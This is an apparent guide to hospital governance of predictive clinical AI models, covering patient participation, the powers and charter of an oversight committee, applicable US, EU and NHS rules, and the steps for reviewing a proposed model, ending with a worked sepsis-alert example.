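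Patients take part most directly as voting members of the committee, where they hear other members' evidence and doubts and can object before a decision is made. The AI Centre for Value Based Healthcare, a British consortium that develops and deploys health care AI, has patients on the committee that reviews its proposals, alongside clinicians, scientists and data protection experts. Two of those patients and the consortium's ethics lead described their work in a guest post for Understanding Patient Data, when the committee had been reviewing proposals for four years.

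But specialists will heavily outnumber that patient. On a committee of ten that decides by majority, a patient who objects alone loses by nine votes to one. Under Michigan's unanimity rule, a single voting patient could stop a model, but it takes unusual confidence to do that when a chief medical officer and a biostatistician both disagree. The patient is also likely to be the only member who isn't paid to attend, and without training may struggle with technical terms such as calibration. A hospital that chooses this form should appoint at least two patients, so that neither is alone, and train and pay them. It should also require at least one of them to be present for any vote.

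*Perspective on patient and non-academic partner engagement for the responsible integration*, a December 2025 paper on health chatbots, points out that researchers and technologists usually hold more power than the patients they invite, unless those patients are privileged themselves. Recruitment is also difficult, because people who are very ill, or who are caring for someone who is, most need a voice but have the least time to take part. The patients scored by a sepsis model are too ill to join a committee, so the hospital has to rely on survivors and on relatives, including those of people who died.

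A separate patient panel avoids some of these problems. Its members can talk without specialists in the room, and a hospital can choose a dozen people with different illnesses and backgrounds, train them once and consult them about many models. But the panel's members do not sit on the committee they advise, and may never learn what it did with their views. Members who serve for years may also come to think like hospital staff.

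If the hospital holds interviews for each model, it can choose people whom that model will affect. For the missed-appointments model, it could ask patients who use wheelchairs what happens when they arrive to find their slot double-booked. A standing panel might not include any wheelchair users. However, the interviewer chooses the questions and summarizes the answers, and interviewees can't correct the summary unless the hospital gives them a way to do so. A few interviews can also reveal a problem without showing how common it is.

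A community board takes a wider view and can include people who are not patients. Stroud, Anzabi and colleagues (2024) describe Mayo Clinic's Health Data and Technology Advisory Board in *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence*. Its members had varied experience of health care and technology and advised the institution's leaders. Researchers, clinicians and administrators could present projects to the board and hear its concerns. The board also wrote a framework for judging AI projects from the point of view of patients and the community. A separate group of specialists assessed whether technologies were suitable for clinical use.

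Such a board can usefully discuss questions that apply to many models, such as whether the hospital may share patient records with a vendor. But Stroud and colleagues say only that staff "can" present projects, not that they must. If presenting is voluntary, the board will mostly see projects whose owners expect a favorable response. It is unclear whether Mayo has changed the arrangement since 2024.

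A survey can supplement any of these. UC Davis Health emailed more than 9,000 patients before introducing an AI scribe, which records visits and drafts the doctor's notes, and received about 1,900 replies, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *UC Davis uses patient feedback to guide AI scribe rollout*. Nearly half of respondents thought the tool would improve care, while others worried about accuracy, privacy and being recorded. A survey can reach more people than a panel can, but about four in five of these patients did not answer, and a committee can't explain a complicated model or follow up on a surprising reply through a questionnaire.

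### Stanford's ethics assessment, step by step

Stanford Health Care involves patients through both a panel and interviews. Its Healthcare Ethical Assessment Lab for AI (HEAL-AI) assesses proposed uses of AI before the health system introduces them. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, and Danton Char, an anesthesiologist and bioethics researcher, direct the lab. The lab's assessment is part of a wider review that also covers usefulness, fairness and cost.

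According to HEAL-AI's *Our Process*, the team starts with an intake interview to learn how the tool works and where it will fit into clinical work, and to make a first list of ethical issues. It then interviews 8 to 10 people from three groups: proposers (the developers and the clinicians planning to introduce the tool), users (the staff who will work with the tool or are already piloting it), and patients (volunteers whom Stanford has treated). If the team divides the interviews evenly, it hears from about three patients for each tool.

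The interviewers ask everyone about benefits, risks, burdens, privacy, consent, cost and bias, and look especially for differences in what the groups expect. For example, a developer may assume that a doctor will check every score, while the doctor assumes that the developer has made checking unnecessary.

The next step is a focus group drawn from the Patient Partner Panel, a standing group of patients and caregivers. Members receive in-person training in the basics of AI and are paid for their time, according to HEAL-AI's *Patient Partner Panel*. Before a session, the ethics team sends them a plain-English account of the tool, covering what it does, why its proposers want it, what is known about its performance and how it might affect patients and staff. The patients then share their thoughts on a moderated video call. The team asks for their preferences on matters such as consent, and whether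 they would rather have more false alarms or more missed cases.

The team sorts the transcripts by theme and drafts a report with recommendations. All panel members, including those who were not in the focus group, can suggest revisions. A group of experts in AI ethics also reviews the draft to check that nothing important is missing and that the recommendations are strong enough. HEAL-AI then sends the report to the proposers and the health system. HEAL-AI designed the process so that a small team without advanced knowledge of machine learning could finish it within 30 days.

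Stanford Health Care's Data Science Executive Committee makes the final decision. The patients and ethicists advise the committee but cannot approve or block a tool.

Ten volunteers joined the panel in the fall of 2024, and at first four of them would meet every couple of months to discuss a tool. By April 2026 the panel had 14 members and held its focus groups monthly, according to a Stanford summary of the editorial by Mello and colleagues. If each session still covers one tool, the panel can discuss about 12 a year. A health system that considers more tools than that has to choose which ones the panel will discuss, and the people who proposed the tools should not make that choice.

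Stanford's recruits, who came from an existing program for patient and family volunteers, are not typical patients. HEAL-AI sought a mix of ages, races, disabilities and health conditions. Some members were new to AI, while others had had long careers in computer science. Stanford "handpicked" one member, Eric Gries, according to STAT News' May 2026 feature *How Stanford patients help expose ‘fault lines’ in health AI adoption*. Gries cared for his wife through a heart transplant and later for his brother-in-law through another. Someone with that history knows how the hospital works at night, which many of its executives do not. But people who volunteer for a hospital have usually stayed with it, so a panel of them may not hear from patients who had a bad experience and went elsewhere.

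Cost may also limit how far other hospitals can copy this approach. Stanford Impact Labs' *Healthcare AI* lists two outside funders, Stanford Impact Labs itself and the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute. An hour of four patients' time costs little, but someone also has to conduct up to ten interviews and analyze the transcripts. HEAL-AI offers free templates for some of this work, including the analysis.

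### What changed because of patients

Patients are reshaping decisions "from alert fatigue to missed diagnoses and overnight blood draws," according to a STAT feature quoted in Stanford Health Policy's *STAT Features Stanford’s Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care*. Hospitals usually discuss alert fatigue as a problem for nurses, but a false alarm from a predictive model can also wake a patient for a blood test. In *Patients Are Auditing Hospital AI Tools*, a short commentary on the program, the physician Yesil (2026) lists worries about communication and trust, such as automated summaries that miss something personal or screens that come between patient and doctor.

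Neither Stanford Health Policy's article nor the summary of the editorial names a tool that the executive committee changed, delayed or refused because of what patients said. HEAL-AI writes that it sometimes helps the organization say no, but does not attribute any refusal to the panel.

HEAL-AI's *Resources* offers three of its assessment reports as examples. They cover a tool that helps radiologists write reports, an AI scribe, and a tool that predicts whether an appeal against an insurer's refusal to pay will succeed and drafts the letter. Only the last makes a prediction, and it is about payment, so none of the examples shows how patients assessed a sepsis or readmission model. The lab's directors have also used interviews with patients and others to write recommendations, published in JAMA, on when hospitals should ask patients about the use of AI, when they should simply tell them and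 when they need do neither. Patients therefore contributed to published advice, but this doesn't show that they changed a hospital's plan.

In an editorial, Mello and colleagues, who are the program's two directors and two patients from its panel, write that patients provide "valuable, actionable insights" and do not delay the assessments. They are best placed to know what happened in the meetings, but they also have reason to think well of the program, and they report no comparison with assessments done without patients.

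UC Davis leaders said in a news release that the survey helped shape how they introduced the scribe and explained it to patients. This claim is more specific than Stanford's, but both are self-reported, and UC Davis's concerns how the tool was introduced rather than the decision to adopt it.

Any hospital with a panel could produce better evidence with almost no extra work. For each model, it would record what patients raised, whether a clinician or ethicist had already raised the same point, which recommendation followed, what the committee decided and what the deployment team then did. After 20 models, the hospital could tell from these records whether patients were finding problems that others had missed, and whether anyone had acted on them.

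### The case against patient members

At a physicians' panel in March 2024, someone said that "clinical transformation with AI is easier without patients." Grace Cordovano, a patient advocate, told Health Populi (*Clinical transformation with AI is easier without patients*, 2024) that she felt insulted on behalf of patients who were working to improve AI. The remark was tactless, but there is a serious argument for it.

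The argument against patient members begins with their lack of technical expertise. A committee exists to catch failures such as the label leakage in Duke's sepsis model for children, which no patient would have found. Training helps only up to a point, and a patient with enough training to question a statistician is no longer typical of patients. On this view, just as airlines do not ask passengers to inspect engines, the hospital protects patients best by filling the committee with people who can tell whether a model works.

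Most patients wouldn't have found the label leakage, but neither would most nurses or lawyers, who have seats because they know other things. Some of a committee's decisions also have no technical answer. Suppose that lowering a sepsis model's threshold would find five more cases and raise 95 more false alarms, or 19 for each extra case. A statistician can calculate that ratio but has no special authority to say whether treating one person sooner is worth waking 19 others for blood tests. Patients who have been treated for sepsis and woken for blood tests can help with that decision.

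Lay people also ask sensible questions about oversight without knowing statistics. In the public deliberations reported in *Community perspectives on health AI* (2026), participants wanted rigorous testing before AI was used in care, and wanted to know who was responsible if it went wrong. One asked "who's controlling the people that's controlling AI?", which a committee should be able to answer.

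Delay is a more practical objection. If a model works, patients miss out on its benefits while it waits for approval. Yesil, who favors involving patients, concedes that gathering detailed feedback is slow and expensive and can't keep up with software updates. Stanford sets a 30-day limit to address this, and according to the editorial, patients have not held up the assessments. But Stanford's team is well funded and has a trained panel ready to meet. A hospital that had to recruit patients for each model would take longer.

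Interviews and focus groups can delay a review, but a patient who sits on the committee and attends its regular meeting adds no time. A hospital can also ask its patient panel to review only models that change what patients experience. Patients have little reason to review a forecast of free beds or an update that doesn't change the alerts, but they should review a new threshold that doubles the number of patients nurses wake at night.

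Critics who call patient participation tokenistic often want patients to have more power. Andrea Downing, a founder of the Light Collective, a patient group concerned with health technology, told the health policy podcast Tradeoffs (2024) that invitations to be "a patient on a panel" began to arrive in 2022. Such invitations do not in themselves give patients any right to decide. *Refusing participation* (Lysen and Wyatt, 2024) goes further and questions the usual assumption that research on health care AI should include patient engagement. Having a patient without influence on a committee may do more harm than having no patient at all, because the hospital can then claim that patients approved a model they had no real chance to reject.

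A committee that wants more than a patient's name on its list of members can make patients' advice harder to ignore. It could be required to send the patient panel a written answer to each recommendation, accepting it or giving a reason for refusing. It could also give votes to two panel members, who would bring the panel's views to the meeting and report back on what happened. Stanford already has a trained panel and written recommendations, but it does not describe any requirement that its executive committee reply.

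## What powers the committee needs and where they come from

At Stanford, patients and ethicists advise, and a separate executive committee decides. Many oversight committees can only advise. *AI Governance in Health Systems*, a 2024 white paper by Parker, Economou and Silcox, reports that some committees may only raise concerns and suggest remedies, while others can approve or veto a model. The paper draws on a working group of six US health systems and interviews with others. Either kind of committee can have the right members and review models carefully but still change nothing if departments can install models without telling it.

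### Six powers and what goes wrong without them

A committee needs the power to require registration of every model, see vendors' performance data, block a purchase or launch or attach conditions to it, order a pause or withdrawal, and draw on staff time and money.

Registration has to come first because a committee can't review a model it doesn't know about. In 2022 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began writing to hospital chief executives to ask for a list of the commercial decision tools they used, the purpose of each tool, and a contact for whoever checked it for unequal effects. A hospital with no model inventory would have had to ask each department. Some of the health systems that Parker and colleagues spoke to were registering, or considering registering, tools that predated their committees. If a hospital skips that step, its committee will be strict with new models while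 the oldest ones keep running, perhaps without ever having been tested locally.

If a vendor won't show how it tested a model, the committee has only the sales presentation to judge it by. A committee needs the definitions and the test population as well as the AUC. Epic's figures for its first sepsis model looked respectable until researchers examined how Epic had defined sepsis. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It advises hospitals to ask before they buy a tool how the vendor validated it, how the vendor looked for bias, and whether the vendor will test or tune it on a sample like the hospital's own patients.

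Medicare's WISeR pilot, in which companies use AI to help decide in advance whether Medicare will pay for a treatment, illustrates what a buyer can find by checking its vendors. In the first three months, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post based on records released after a lawsuit.

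The committee needs the power to block both purchases and launches. Some models arrive in EHR upgrades at no extra charge, so there is no purchase to block. But if the committee can stop only launches, it will often first see a model after the hospital has paid for it, and refusing it will mean telling an executive that the money has been lost.

A committee needs the power to approve models with conditions, because if it can only say yes or no, it will approve doubtful models or reject useful ones. For example, it might let a sepsis model run on two wards for six months if the deployment team reports positive predictive value every month and checks sensitivity among patients who need an interpreter. The approval should end automatically if the reports don't arrive. Otherwise the committee has to find the time and courage to end it, and a temporary approval can easily become permanent.

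A model can become inaccurate within months of approval, so the committee also needs the power to order a pause or withdrawal. Someone must be able to act on its behalf at any time, including nights and weekends. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to have a backup process ready so that care continues when a tool goes offline. Without one, staff may be afraid to switch off a model they know is failing.

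A committee needs staff time to use its powers. If it receives 40 proposals a year and each needs 60 hours of an analyst's time, the reviews take 2,400 hours, which is more than one full-time job. Monitoring the models already in use takes additional time. Health systems told Parker and colleagues that relying on volunteers is not sustainable. A committee that can't assign an analyst has to let each deployment team test its own model. One remedy is to charge the cost of local validation to the department that wants the model, which also shows the department the full cost before it commits.

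### Where the powers come from

These powers have to come from a policy that the board or chief executive adopts, and the staff who control a step that every model must pass enforce it. Purchasing staff can refuse to process a contract that has no committee approval, and the IT staff who run the EHR can refuse to switch on a model that isn't in the inventory. Some of the health systems Parker and colleagues interviewed had set up such checks with their IT and procurement offices. Tools still got past these checks at times, and it was hard to notice when a vendor added AI to a product the hospital already owned.

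The IT check is probably the more valuable of the two. A free trial or an EHR upgrade may never reach the purchasing office, but almost any model that scores patients in real time needs a connection to the EHR.

The hospital's power over a vendor comes from the contract and is greatest before signing and at renewal. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a set of slides for New York health centers, recommends contracts that require vendors to be open about training data and give the buyer a right to audit and a way to end the contract. It acknowledges that small clinics have little bargaining power. CHAI's free playbooks include sample contract terms from two large health systems, Mercy and Kaiser Permanente, which a small hospital could use as a starting point.

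The joint guidance also recommends audit rights so that the hospital can check whether the vendor keeps to the agreement on patient data. For a predictive model, the hospital also needs the right to test the model's performance on its own patients, publish the results, get notice before each update, and switch the model off without a penalty.

### Advisory and deciding committees

Parker and colleagues found that health systems differed in who had final authority. Some left the decision to whoever was paying for the tool. Others gave it to the review team or a larger governance group, and others kept it with senior executives, who relied on the reviewers' recommendations.

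An advisory committee leaves the decision with the people who are already accountable for the result. A chief medical officer has to compare a sepsis model with other uses of the same money, such as two more nurses at night, and a committee that reviews only models can't make that comparison. Advisers may also be franker. Some reviewers will soften their findings if they must either stop a popular project or approve it, whereas an adviser can write that the model missed two-thirds of cases and leave the executive to justify buying it anyway. One executive who ignores clear advice is also easier to hold accountable than 20 committee members who took a vote.

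The case for letting the committee decide is that advice tends to fail when it is most needed, which is when a flawed model has strong support. For example, reviewers may find that a model doesn't work on the hospital's patients after an executive has already announced it and shortly before the vendor's discount ends. A committee that can only advise will lose many of these arguments, and its members may learn to avoid them. The power to decide also gets the committee better evidence, because teams that need its approval have a reason to answer its questions. If they need only its opinion, they can launch with those questions still open.

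Parker and colleagues write that governance structures can vary widely and still be effective. They relied on what health systems told them and did not compare results, so a hospital has to weigh the arguments for each structure. For any model that can change a patient's treatment, the case is stronger for a committee that decides than for one that only advises, provided that a senior executive can overrule its decisions in writing. The chief medical officer can then still balance the model against the hospital's other needs, but is accountable for the choice. An advisory committee is enough for a model that forecasts how many beds will be free.

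A deciding committee should rule on whether a model is safe and fit for its purpose, while executives choose which projects the hospital should pursue. Parker and colleagues recommend this division, with leaders setting the AI strategy and the governance body reviewing individual tools. A committee that did both might approve a weak model because it had already included the project in its own plan.

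### CommonSpirit, Intermountain and Yale New Haven

CommonSpirit Health, a system of 150 hospitals, has a committee with binding power. *Avoiding Missteps*, an account of the American Hospital Association's leadership summit in July 2026, describes CommonSpirit's Enterprise Data and Governance Committee, whose 25 members come from technology, clinical care, ethics, mission and finance. By then the committee had rejected 17 proposed uses of AI. It had also dropped an AI scribe vendor during a contract renegotiation because the vendor couldn't meet CommonSpirit's requirements on the use of patient data.

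A scribe is not a predictive model, and the AHA doesn't report how many of the 17 rejected uses involved a predictive model, why the committee rejected them or how many proposals it considered. CommonSpirit tracks 260 active AI tools. If the committee had approved all 260 and rejected 17, it would have rejected about 6% of proposals, but some tools may be older than the committee and some proposers may have given up before a decision. The vendor's removal is better evidence of the committee's power than the 17 rejections because CommonSpirit already had a contract with that company. It helped that the contract was open for renegotiation. A committee that found the same problem a year into a five-year contract might have had to accept it or pay to end the contract.

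Intermountain Health, which has 33 hospitals and more than 400 clinics, made every existing board committee responsible for AI instead of creating a standalone AI committee. Its chief executive, Rob Allen, wrote this responsibility into each committee's charter. Groups called PULSE teams evaluate, approve and carry out AI projects in their own areas, and aim to decide on an idea within 30 days. Board committees have more authority than any committee of hospital staff, and a team that knows its own area can work quickly.

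But when one team evaluates, approves and carries out a project, the project gets no independent review. Joyce and colleagues advise against this overlap between reviewers and deployers. For example, a team responsible for clinic scheduling might approve a model that predicts missed appointments and suits the clinics, without asking which patients will be double-booked. The PULSE teams do cover risk, legal and compliance questions, so someone may well raise the issue. A hospital that copies the arrangement could reduce the danger by having a team from another area review each high-risk model.

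Yale New Haven Health added AI oversight to its existing governance for digital tools. In November 2025, about 15% of its digital health applications openly used AI, and its chief digital health officer, Lee Schwamm, thought the share could reach 60% within a year (Cheney 2025, *Making AI Guidance a Part of Digital Health Governance*). If it did, a separate structure for AI would soon have reviewed most of the same applications as the existing one.

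The health system added an AI implementation advisory committee. Schwamm said that its recommendations may advance to deployment, go back for refinement or be declined, which suggests that someone else makes the final decision. But much of the advice comes from members who could act on it themselves, such as the chief information officer and the chief quality officer, so the committee can expect more deference than one made up of ward nurses and analysts.

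According to the American Medical Association (AMA), one of the first choices a health system must make is whether to create a new structure or widen the role of an existing technology committee. Using the existing committee makes sense if it can already stop a project and the hospital adds someone who can test a model. A committee that has never refused anything won't start doing so because it is given AI to review.

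### Escalation, appeal and emergency approval

A committee that meets once a month needs rules for what happens between meetings. According to the blog p4sc4l's summary of CHAI's playbooks, the hospital must specify who receives a concern, what triggers a report, how fast the recipient has to respond and who may suspend the tool, because telling staff to "escalate to the governance committee" isn't enough. Someone must also tell the person who raised the concern what happened.

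For a sepsis model, the rule might require the model's owner to inform the committee's chair within one working day if PPV stays below 10% for two weeks. If a patient may have been harmed, any clinician can call the safety officer on duty, who can pause the model immediately and must tell the chief medical officer within 24 hours. Setting out these steps in advance means that a nurse on a night shift doesn't have to work out whom to call.

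A deployment team should be able to appeal if it believes the committee overlooked evidence or broke its own rules. The appeal should go to an executive who neither proposed the model nor pays for it. If the team has new evidence, it should submit a new proposal to the committee instead.

In an override, the executive accepts that the committee may be right about the risks and goes ahead anyway. According to Parker and colleagues, if leaders decide that a tool is a high priority despite the committee's advice against it, the committee can then work with the developer or the tool's internal owner to reduce the risks it found. This keeps the reviewers involved, but it can mean that every refusal merely delays a tool. To prevent that, the executive should sign a statement of the risks, the reasons for accepting them and the date on which the override expires, and the board should receive a copy.

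Emergency approval is for cases in which waiting for the next meeting could harm patients. For example, a hospital might need help sorting a surge of patients during an epidemic, or a vendor might have to replace a faulty version overnight. A vendor's deadline does not qualify. Two members, one a clinician and one able to judge the data, could approve the model for named units for 30 days. The approval would then lapse unless the full committee confirmed it.

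Fewer people should have to agree to pause a model than to approve one, because a pause usually returns staff to a way of working they know. But if a model has run for years, some staff may never have worked without it, so the person who orders the pause should also start the procedure that replaces the model.

### To whom the committee should report

The chief medical officer or the head of quality is a better person for the committee to report to than the chief information officer, because they already answer for harm to patients. Many committees grow out of the IT department, but the chief information officer is under the same pressure to bring in new technology as the digital executives who chair some committees. Either the chief medical officer or the head of quality can still be a model's main supporter, so the committee's chair should have the right to go directly to the board's quality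 committee.

The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to keep their governing board informed about their use of AI, its results and any adverse events. The board needs a short report, perhaps four times a year, on how many models are in use, how many of them the committee has never reviewed, what the committee refused or paused, which of its conditions are overdue and which of its decisions an executive overrode. The number of completed reviews measures only how much work the committee does.

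In a system with several hospitals, the charter must also specify which decisions are made centrally. Parker and colleagues found that in some systems a central team made detailed recommendations and each site made its own decision. Other systems reviewed legal and privacy questions centrally and left performance and clinical fit to the sites. However decisions are divided, a hospital should be free to apply stricter standards than the central ones, since its patients may differ, but not more lenient ones.

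### What outside bodies require

None of the laws in this table requires a hospital to set up an oversight committee, but some require a result that is hard to achieve without one.

| | Binding on hospitals? | What it asks of them |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance (2025) | No | A governance structure, which need not be a separate committee |
| Joint Commission certification (2026) | No | Standards in five areas, one of them governance |
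| US nondiscrimination rule (Section 1557) | Yes, if they take federal health funds | A result: reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination |
| US transparency rule for certified EHRs | No, it binds software developers | Nothing |
| FDA guidance on decision support software | No, it advises manufacturers | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems, once the duties apply | Competent overseers, monitoring, and suspension if there is a risk |
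| English NHS standard DCB0160 | Yes | A named clinical safety officer and a written safety case |

*Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and other law firm lawyers, describes the 2025 guidance as non-binding. The guidance calls for a formal governance structure led by someone with expertise in technology, but lets each hospital decide what form the structure takes.

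The Joint Commission followed it in June 2026 with a voluntary certification. The program assesses the organization and does not certify individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*, and an organization can apply even if the Joint Commission doesn't accredit it. Days earlier, CHAI had released eight playbooks on how to meet the standards. The playbooks are more specific about structure, and in its slides on them CHAI tells organizations to form a committee drawn from several departments. Olsen (2026), in *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*, reports that the Joint Commission's leaders designed the certification to suit organizations from major health systems to small rural clinics, so it probably doesn't require one kind of committee.

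Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey health system, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certification. URAC, a rival accreditor, gave its first AI accreditations in August to Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx (Pennic, 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*). Certification can give a committee a deadline and help it argue for funds. It is evidence that a hospital has procedures, but it doesn't show that a particular model, such as one that predicts sepsis, works.

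Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, which include nearly all US hospitals. A 2024 rule applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools." Since May 2025, it has required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce any risk of discrimination from using them. In November 2026, Nonalgorithmic still described the rule as the federal minimum for many of these tools.

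The rule doesn't require a committee, but Parker and colleagues point out that investigators will look at whether the health system has a way to review the tools it adopts. An oversight committee's minutes and test results would be good evidence that it does. The rule also has gaps that a committee should not copy. Impact Pro's developer had left race out of the model, so a hospital that checked only whether race was an input would have found nothing wrong, although the general ban on discrimination would still have applied. The government's commentary on the rule also places patient scheduling outside the provision on decision support tools, so a model that predicts missed appointments might not be reviewed under that provision at all.

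**Transparency in certified EHRs.** Most hospitals use EHR software certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). Since January 2025, a certified product that supplies a predictive tool has had to show users 31 facts about it, including who funded it, what data its developers trained it on, how they validated it and what its known risks are. The developers have also had to manage those risks.

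In December 2025, ONC proposed to drop both requirements, and it did so in a final rule of October 2026, known as HTI-5. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that the agency scaled back much of its original plan. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, confirms that the final rule still removes these "model cards". The old requirements stand until their removal takes effect on December 28, 2026, so as of early December a committee has a few weeks to save the cards for every model it uses.

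According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance was a burden on developers, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. Clinicians did rarely open the cards, but some commenters on the proposal replied that the real readers were hospitals' governance, purchasing and safety staff. Vendors may keep publishing the information, but a hospital that wants to be sure of getting it should put the 31 items in its contracts and require a new set with each update.

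**FDA guidance.** Under US law, decision support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyze images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information, must advise a clinician and not a patient, and must let the clinician check the basis for its advice. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted these conditions narrowly and treated time-critical alerts and risk scores for a specific disease as devices. In January 2026 the agency replaced that guidance with a more permissive version, under which it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation. The guidance explains the FDA's interpretation of the law to manufacturers and places no requirements on hospital committees. Joyce and colleagues want policymakers to clarify how the rules for commercial tools differ from those for tools hospitals build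 themselves. A committee should ask each vendor to state in writing whether its model is a device and, if not, how it meets the four conditions.

The **EU AI Act** of 2024 places duties on "deployers," which include hospitals. For a high-risk system, a hospital must follow the maker's instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the maker and the authorities. Of the laws covered here, this one comes closest to requiring a power to pause. High-risk systems include those that triage emergency patients and most AI that counts as a medical device, which would usually cover a sepsis model. A model that predicts missed appointments is probably not high-risk.

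As passed, the Act applies these duties to emergency triage from August 2026 and to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. It has also proposed changing how the Act treats medical devices. A European hospital should have its lawyers confirm which dates apply before it plans around the later ones.

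In the English NHS, the standard DCB0160 requires an organization that deploys health software to appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in managing risk. The organization must also keep a hazard log and a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that the software is safe enough to use. A companion standard, DCB0129, makes similar demands of the manufacturer. The officer gives staff a single contact, which many committees do not. But one clinician is unlikely to spot label leakage or an unfair scheduling rule, so a hospital with many models would benefit from having both an officer and a committee, with the officer as a member.

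### A short charter

A charter that grants the six powers can fit on two pages. The board should adopt it and the chief executive should sign it, because a purchasing clerk or an EHR analyst will need to point to it when refusing someone senior. These ten clauses would be enough for most hospitals:

1. The committee oversees every predictive model that can affect patients' care or access to it, whether the hospital built the model, bought it or received it in an upgrade.
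2. Nobody may run a model on patient data, even in a silent trial, until the model inventory lists its purpose, its version and the person accountable for it. Owners of models already in use have six months to register them.
3. Purchasing staff will not complete a contract for a model, and IT staff will not switch one on, without the committee's written approval.
4. Every contract for a model gives the hospital the vendor's validation results and definitions, notice of updates, the right to test the model on its own patients, and the right to stop using it.
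5. The committee may approve a model, refuse it, or approve it with conditions and an end date. Anyone who built, chose or sells the model leaves before the vote.
6. The chair, the chief medical officer or the safety officer on duty may pause any model at once. Only the committee may restart it, and the committee may order its withdrawal.
7. In an emergency, one clinical member and one data science member may together approve a model for up to 30 days in named units.
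8. A deployment team may appeal to an executive with no stake in the model. The chief executive may override the committee only in a signed statement that gives reasons and an end date and goes to the board.
9. The hospital pays for the analysts the committee needs and gives its members time for the work. The committee may require a department to supply data and staff for a review.
10. The committee reports to the chief medical officer and, every three months, to the board's quality committee, which its chair may also approach directly at any time.

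## Reviewing a proposed model, step by step

A charter gives the committee the right to refuse a model, but deployment teams are more likely to accept a refusal if the committee can show how it made the decision. Four published procedures for reviewing a proposal differ mainly in the names of their stages.

The broadest list of steps comes from the Health AI Partnership, which interviewed 89 people between April 2022 and January 2023 about how organizations adopt AI. *Organizational Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Kim, Boag and colleagues, 2023) sorts their answers into eight decision points. An organization chooses a problem, works out what a product would need in order to help, defines success, designs the workflow, tests the product in its own setting, rolls it out, monitors it, and eventually updates or removes it. Of the 70 interviewees from partner organizations, 34 had technical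 roles and 12 had clinical ones, so the list may reflect developers' experience better than nurses'. Balu and Hasan were still presenting the eight points in June 2025, in *Bridging the AI Digital Divide in the Safety Net*.

*Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes Stanford Health Care's three-stage assessment for fair, useful and reliable AI models (FURM). Reviewers first ask what problem the model would solve and whether the likely benefit justifies the cost and the ethical risks. They then plan how to install it and, finally, how to measure its effect. Stanford was still using FURM in January 2026, according to *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (Healthcare Innovation, 2026).

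Duke's framework, published in 2022, divides a model's life into development, silent evaluation, a small-scale test of effectiveness, and general deployment (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026, *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*). Checkpoints along the way have their own forms, and the May 2024 drafts of these forms list the evidence a team might submit. Duke Health still uses checkpoints, but its *News & Events* lists a March 2026 webinar on updates to the oversight policy, so the forms may have changed. UW Health's two-stage intake form dates from 2022, and it is unclear whether the health system still uses it.

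A hospital can combine these procedures into a review with seven steps.

| Step | Document | Who examines it | What stops the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Two-page form on the problem, the model and its owner | The committee's core members | No owner, or no action that follows from the score |
| Sorting by risk | One-page rating with reasons | Two members, one a clinician | Nothing, but a disputed rating goes to the higher level |
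| Local validation | Protocol written in advance, then a report of results | A statistician from outside the deployment team | The vendor refuses the test, or results fall below the protocol's minimum |
| Silent trial | Comparison of live scores with the validation report | A data scientist and an informatics specialist | Missing data, or far more alerts than forecast |
| Workflow and capacity | Workflow diagram and staffing plan | Nurses and managers from the units affected | Nobody has time to answer the alerts |
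| Ethics review | Account of who benefits, who bears the burdens and what patients will know | An ethicist, the equity member and patients | A serious harm that no change in the model or its use would prevent |
| Decision | Signed decision with conditions and an end date | The full committee | A condition that the deployment team can't meet |

### Intake

The first form should be short enough for a ward doctor to complete alone. Liao and colleagues report that at UW Health, the requester answered the basic questions. The committee then discussed the proposal before appointing a subcommittee to help answer the remaining questions. Clinicians could therefore propose a model without knowing what calibration was, and the subcommittee's experts worked only on proposals that had passed the first discussion.

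The committee should first establish what problem the model would solve, because many proposals begin with a product. Some of Kim and colleagues' interviewees described purchases that started with a clinical leader's connection to a vendor. Interviewees also said simple rule-based software could often do the job more transparently and with fewer resources. They warned that well-funded departments such as cardiology may get their problems solved before pediatrics or women's health do. The form should therefore record who suggested the product, how staff handle the problem now and what simpler remedies they have tried.

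The committee can review a model more easily if it already knows about the simpler tools. Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke* extends registration to formulas and rules that clinicians have agreed on, so reviewers can look up the checklist that a new model would replace. By October 2025, Duke also had a single intake for all technology decisions, with added oversight for AI, according to *Duke Health Tightens AI Governance, Scales Pilots* (2025). The person proposing a model therefore doesn't have to guess which committee should receive it.

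A hypothetical hospital admits 10,000 patients a year, 600 of whom have sepsis. The chief of medicine wants to buy a sepsis model that sends at most one alert per admission. The vendor reports a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. On those figures, the model would flag 480 of the 600 patients with sepsis and 940 of the 9,400 without it, for a total of 1,420 alerts a year and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 34%.

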